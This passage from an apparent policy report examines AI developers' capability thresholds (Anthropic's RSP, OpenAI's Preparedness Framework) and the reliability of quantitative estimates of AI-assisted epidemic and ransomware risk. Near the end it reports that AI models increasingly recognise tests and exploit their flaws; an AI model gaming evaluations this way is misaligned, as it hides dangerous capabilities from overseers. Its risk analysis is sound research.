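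Anthropic has kept revising the policy. In April 2026 it clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It revised its threshold for novel weapons in May and changed the one for automated research again in July. Under the July version, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it by the same amount. Two equally capable models could therefore fall on different sides of the threshold if, for example, one arrived during a shortage of computing power. This makes some sense because Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway progress, but the company must now explain what is driving progress as well as test what its models can do. A model would also cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost.

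### OpenAI's High and Critical designations

OpenAI followed a similar course under its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP. The 2025 version requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with High capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity. For a Critical capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) records another precautionary designation, for cybersecurity, in February 2026. Because OpenAI could release both products with extra safeguards, it could act without settling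 what they were capable of.

On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it designated the model Critical (*Path to Astra*, 2026), and two days later it began a limited release. Axios reported that OpenAI would restrict the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

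OpenAI declared that a model had crossed its highest threshold, which is evidence against a simple version of the worry about incentives. The declaration placed burdens on the company but did not stop the release. A company is more likely to admit that a model is dangerous when it can still release the model. OpenAI could block the most dangerous uses and sell the rest of the product. Anthropic, by contrast, had expected its next thresholds to require protection against states, which it could not achieve by filtering a few kinds of request.

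Cybersecurity test results may also be less ambiguous than biology results, because testers can watch a model attempt a whole attack on a practice network. OpenAI still had to judge whether the risk remaining under its restrictions was acceptable.

In August 2026 Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face break-in. Stronger rules would need to cover testing as well as deployment.

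### Why safeguards are hard to remove

Anthropic presented ASL-3 as provisional. If further tests had shown that Opus 4 was below the threshold, the company could have gone back to its baseline safeguards. Instead, the July 2026 version of the RSP makes a lasting commitment to maintain or improve the protections for models that can help with known weapons, though Anthropic may change the details.

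To remove the protections, the company would need a strong argument that its models cannot give this help, and neither its quick tests nor the laboratory trials have provided one. The argument is harder to make for newer models. Anthropic treated Opus 5 as dangerous partly because it was more capable than models that already had the protections, so a precaution can pass from one model to the next without anyone establishing that the first one needed it. This matters little while the safeguards impose little burden. If they blocked much useful research, the company would have to decide how much evidence was enough to lift them, a question it could leave open when it added them.

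## How reliable the available risk estimates are

A company can use a risk estimate to pass or fail a model only if the estimate falls clearly on one side of the limit. If the limit is a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe per year, an estimate of 0.001% to 0.01% is uncertain by a factor of ten but still well below the limit. With an estimate of 0.01% to 1%, the company can't tell whether the model passes. The most developed estimates for AI concern engineered epidemics and cyberattacks, and they are often uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

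### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of expert views on AI and biological weapons, which the institute calls the largest of its kind. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then said how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios about what language models could do.

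The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

The experts also estimated how much safeguards would reduce the risk. If AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell back to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the added risk, if AI companies kept their models' weights private and guarded against jailbreaks, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. But AI companies can't pass a screening law, so a company that cited 0.4% as its own residual risk would be taking credit for a safeguard it doesn't control.

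*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the paper behind these figures, reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The researchers then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in April 2025.

Taken literally, the experts' answers implied that the risk was now about 1.5%, unless safeguards had reduced it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later survey, which the institute began after August 2025. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate for 2028 was only 0.3%, the same as the earlier baseline, although this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

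The two groups were made up of different people, and the later one may have given a lower estimate because of companies' safeguards. People may also find it easier to say that a hypothetical capability would multiply the risk by five than to raise their estimate once the capability arrives. A regulator that planned to act when the forecast reached 1% would have acted on the earlier group's answers but not the later group's.

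Medians also don't show how much individual forecasters disagree. In the later survey, a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. These figures cover laboratory accidents as well as attacks, whether or not AI is involved, so a company could not compare them directly with a limit on the risk that its own model adds.

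### Testing the forecasters

It would take a very long time to find out which of these forecasts is right. A decade without such an epidemic is 97% likely if the yearly risk is 0.3%, and 86% likely if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

Parry and colleagues could check a related prediction much sooner. Before the results of the 153-person laboratory trial were known, they asked the forecasters how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

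| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists did worst, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

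In the institute's 2025 study, experts expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a test of virology knowledge. In the later survey, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people in a laboratory. A risk estimate based on test scores depends on both judgments, and the two errors may or may not partly cancel out.

Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This was a small change, given that novices with AI succeeded only about a fifth as often as the median forecaster had predicted. It may be reasonable, because the trial tested models from mid-2025 and the forecast was for 2028.

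The range of estimates also narrowed, but this is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, and people can converge on a wrong answer. Even the 15 participants who had best predicted the laboratory trial disagreed widely in their original forecasts of the risk that someone will start an epidemic, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.01% to about 0.7%.

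### Building an epidemic estimate from its parts

A model that breaks the risk into stages can show where such disagreement comes from. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) presents one for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. The model multiplies the number of people with relevant training and money by the share who could make the virus, the share of those who would avoid being caught or otherwise stopped, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20%.

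The AI scenario assumes a trial has found that AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus by ten percentage points and helps them write attack plans that expert judges rate as satisfactory. The last column below shows the product of Righetti's central figures, assuming that two-thirds of the biologists and about a quarter of everyone else get past the other obstacles.

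| Group | Number of people | Could make the virus: now, with AI | Would try each year, per million able: now, with AI | Yearly chance of an epidemic: now, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.12%, 0.24% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.03%, 0.69% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.01%, 0.21% |

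The totals are about 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's own simulations, which vary every input across its range, give 0.15% and 1.05%. The ranges are wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% now and from 0.15% to 12.75% with AI.

Some inputs have good data behind them. Surveys of degree holders help show how many people have the training, and records of past epidemics show how many people might die. But there is very little data on how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti looked at known cases of people seeking biological weapons, which suggested about 0.01 attempts per million graduates a year. A comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people, ten times as high.

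Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about eight cases involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number was more than ten a year.

The AI scenario also assumes that people outside the PhD group would be twice as likely to try once AI made success more likely. Without it, the total in the table would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. A laboratory trial cannot test this assumption, because the volunteers are not deciding whether to attack anyone.

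Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Their medians were 0.1% now and 0.6% with AI, close to Righetti's, but some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap. The reviewers had also read a draft with Righetti's estimates, which weakens the support their agreement provides. The Forecasting Research Institute's similar result is not fully independent either, because Righetti used data from its survey and recruited the superforecasters on its recommendation.

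### A ransomware model step by step

Cyberattacks should be easier to estimate, because criminals carry out many of them every year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models from a project led by SaferAI. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method. The most closely studied of the nine models covers moderately skilled criminals who break into a small company through its internet-facing software, then hold its data to ransom.

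The model calculates:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

To calculate the chance of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access and moving through a network. They kept only the tactics whose failure would stop the attack, and assumed the attacker must succeed at all of them. They then multiplied together the chance of success at each step, given success at the step before.

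The researchers next estimated the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. For this baseline they used police and government statistics, security company reports and case studies, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. An outside specialist checked each baseline model, and the researchers usually accepted the suggested changes. The baseline therefore rests largely on data, though someone still had to decide which past cases were similar enough to count.

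The estimate of AI's effect rests mostly on expert judgment. To represent what a model can do, the researchers used Cybench, a set of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of tests based on real software flaws. They told experts the hardest task an AI model could complete, then asked how well an attacker with that model would do at each step of an attack, how many attackers there would be and how much damage they would cause.

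SaferAI approached 43 experts for this exercise and nine accepted. A full set of answers was 50 estimates per expert, one for each of ten inputs at each of five levels of AI capability, all with a range and a reason. The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. Some answers were still odd. One expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same figure for every level of capability.

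Finally, the researchers repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges to get a spread of possible yearly damage. Small disagreements compound in such a calculation. If an attack has five steps and one expert gives each a 50% chance of success while another gives 60%, their estimates of the attack's overall chance of success are about 3% and 8%. If the second expert also doubles the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per successful attack, that expert's expected damage is about 20 times as high.

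The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI model became more capable, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. The average damage was higher than the damage in at least three quarters of the simulated results, which means a few very bad outcomes largely determined the average.

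Getting these estimates from human experts took so long that the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts. Its probability estimates were within about 6% of the human ones on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with Claude's. The human experts may be wrong too, but a company could substantially cut its reported risk just by replacing them with a language model.

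Language models also tend to agree with each other, which can make their estimates look more reliable than they are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compared their estimates of existential risk from AI with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the language models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the researchers' ran from 0% to 70%. Models that learn from similar text may repeat the same common answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who have studied the question separately.

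In seven of SaferAI's nine scenarios, the AI models available in October 2025 raised the estimated damage. The calculation assumes that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities, with no working safeguards, so it does not measure residual risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now. SaferAI is the leading advocate of limits on estimated risk, so this advice is strong evidence that the estimates are not yet ready for that purpose.

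### The case against relying on probabilities

Some critics doubt that better surveys and models would solve the problem. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are three ways to support a probability: counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents; calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with asteroids; and relying on personal judgment. They think that only personal judgment is available for human extinction caused by AI. Good forecasters earn trust by being right about many ordinary events, but that record is little evidence of whether they can distinguish a 1% chance of something unprecedented from a 0.01% chance.

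They also make an argument about legitimacy. When a government restricts what people may do, it owes them reasons they can examine, and "experts feel that the risk is 5%" is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

This argument is convincing for extinction but only partly applies to misuse, because there are many past ransomware attacks to count and a few past attempts to make biological weapons. In Righetti's model, it applies mainly to the number of people who would try, because past cases are few and poorly recorded. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies would also include cheap safeguards, which the break-even calculation supports even at very low probabilities. Their argument matters more for a decision to withhold a model, because the case for withholding often depends on the probability they distrust.

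Another criticism is that the estimates rest on weak evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed studies of whether AI increases biological risk and found them early-stage, often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. Researchers have since published a large laboratory trial and more detailed risk models, so the criticism of the methods is now somewhat weaker. But the connection between what people can do in a laboratory and what attackers will do is still largely speculative.

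In the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI capabilities are advancing quickly, while evidence about risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. This is true even of harms that are already happening. There are many documented cases of people using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. With so little data on existing harms, a precise estimate of the risk of AI-assisted epidemics deserves great suspicion.

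The *International AI Safety Report* also warns that AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit flaws in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This affects both capability thresholds and risk estimates. SaferAI's risk models start from a benchmark score, so if that score is too low, the estimated risk will be too low as well, however carefully experts estimate the other inputs.

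### The incentive to report a low number

A company that must stay below a risk limit has a financial reason to report a low estimate, and it can do so without lying. In Righetti's scenario, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. He gives ranges for how many biologists and graduates would try to make a virus, and the low ends are a tenth of his central figures. A company that used a tenth of the central figure for every group could report an added risk of about 0.09%, just below a limit of 0.1%, and cite published research to support most of the change. Figures ten times as high as Righetti's would give about 9%.

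The company could also choose how to combine opinions. The 1,321 AI researchers' estimates of the danger to humanity's survival had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a company with a limit of 10% would pass only if it used the median. Or it could narrow the scenario. Righetti's model leaves out attacks by states and the use of anthrax, which he says need separate analysis, but a company could present the total for lone attackers as though it covered biological weapons in general.

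Outside groups have incentives too. An organisation that campaigns for stricter rules may prefer a high estimate, and one that promotes risk modelling wants its models to look useful. These incentives are a good reason for people with different interests to check the same calculation.

Supporters of quantification reply that a number makes such choices easier to see. Murray and colleagues argue that detailed published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. The uncertainty of Righetti's reviewers, for example, spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic and about 1,000 for expected deaths. A government that wanted a better estimate would therefore learn more from intelligence about would-be attackers, or from research on how a released virus would spread, than from another count of science graduates.

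The reply holds only if the company publishes its inputs. Stating only that the risk is 0.09% reveals no more about the company's assumptions than calling it "very low", and may be more misleading because the figure looks like a measurement. With the inputs, a critic can see that the company assumed very few people would attempt an attack and ask why.

A regulator could also set the least certain inputs instead of leaving them to each company. One such input is the number of people who want to start an epidemic, which doesn't depend much on which company's model they use. The regulator, with help from intelligence agencies, could choose one figure for the whole industry and revise it each year. Each company would then estimate only what it can test, such as how much its model helps and how often its safeguards fail. The common figure might still be wrong, but no company could choose a lower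 one to get a model released.

### What nuclear regulators did with uncertain estimates

Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem in the 1970s. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, was the first full attempt to calculate the risk of a severe accident at a commercial reactor. The analysts used the probabilities of equipment failures and operators' mistakes to estimate the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its public summary compared the risk of dying in a reactor accident with the risk of being killed by a meteorite.

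In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the central figures were too high or too low. It also criticised the summary, which many people had used to argue that reactors were acceptably safe. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's overall risk figure reliable.

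Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread what was happening. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had focused on. The study was therefore more useful for finding weak points than for deciding how safe reactors were.

The commission later used the method much more widely. In 1988 it asked the operators of American nuclear plants to look for weaknesses specific to each plant, and most used this kind of analysis to do so. Companies that propose new reactor designs must now do such an analysis too, which lets engineers compare designs and see which changes reduce the risk most.

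Murray and colleagues cite nuclear power as an industry that moved from describing risk in words to estimating it in numbers, and hope that AI can do the same. The history of nuclear power supports that hope, but it also shows that an industry can benefit from risk models for years before it can trust their estimates of total risk. AI developers should expect their first estimates of total risk to be less reliable than Rasmussen's, because nuclear analysts had records of how often pumps and valves failed, and AI developers lack comparable records.

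### Ranking risks and setting limits

Risk estimates are most dependable when the same unknown affects both options being compared. If one safeguard stops nine attacks in ten and another stops five in ten, the first is better whether there is one attack a year or 100. A company can therefore use a risk model to choose between safeguards against the same attack without knowing how common the attack is.

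Comparing different dangers is harder, because the estimated number of would-be bioterrorists may be wrong in a different way from the estimated number of ransomware gangs. Large differences can still be informative. Righetti estimates that his AI scenario would raise expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with an upper estimate of 305,000. He concludes that this would justify specific safeguards, but that governments should weigh the risk against other threats to public health, such as natural pandemics.

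A risk model can also show that two changes together are far more dangerous than either alone. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if the share of graduates who would attempt an attack rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer that tested only laboratory skill would miss the possibility that making attacks easier also leads more people to attempt them.

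Deciding whether a model passes a risk limit requires the most precise estimates, but even a wide range can sometimes settle part of the decision. Righetti concludes that AI in his scenario, without safeguards, would plausibly add 0.1 to 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, with a central estimate of about one. If a regulator allowed at most 0.1 points, almost the whole range would exceed the limit, and the company would have good reason to add safeguards.

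The same range is much less useful for deciding how strong those safeguards must be. They would have to stop 90% of the added risk if the central figure is right and 99% if the top of the range is right, while the company would need no safeguards if the bottom is right. A cautious regulator could require companies to plan for the top of the range, but it would have to justify that choice by the harm it wanted to prevent, because the estimate cannot show which figure is right.
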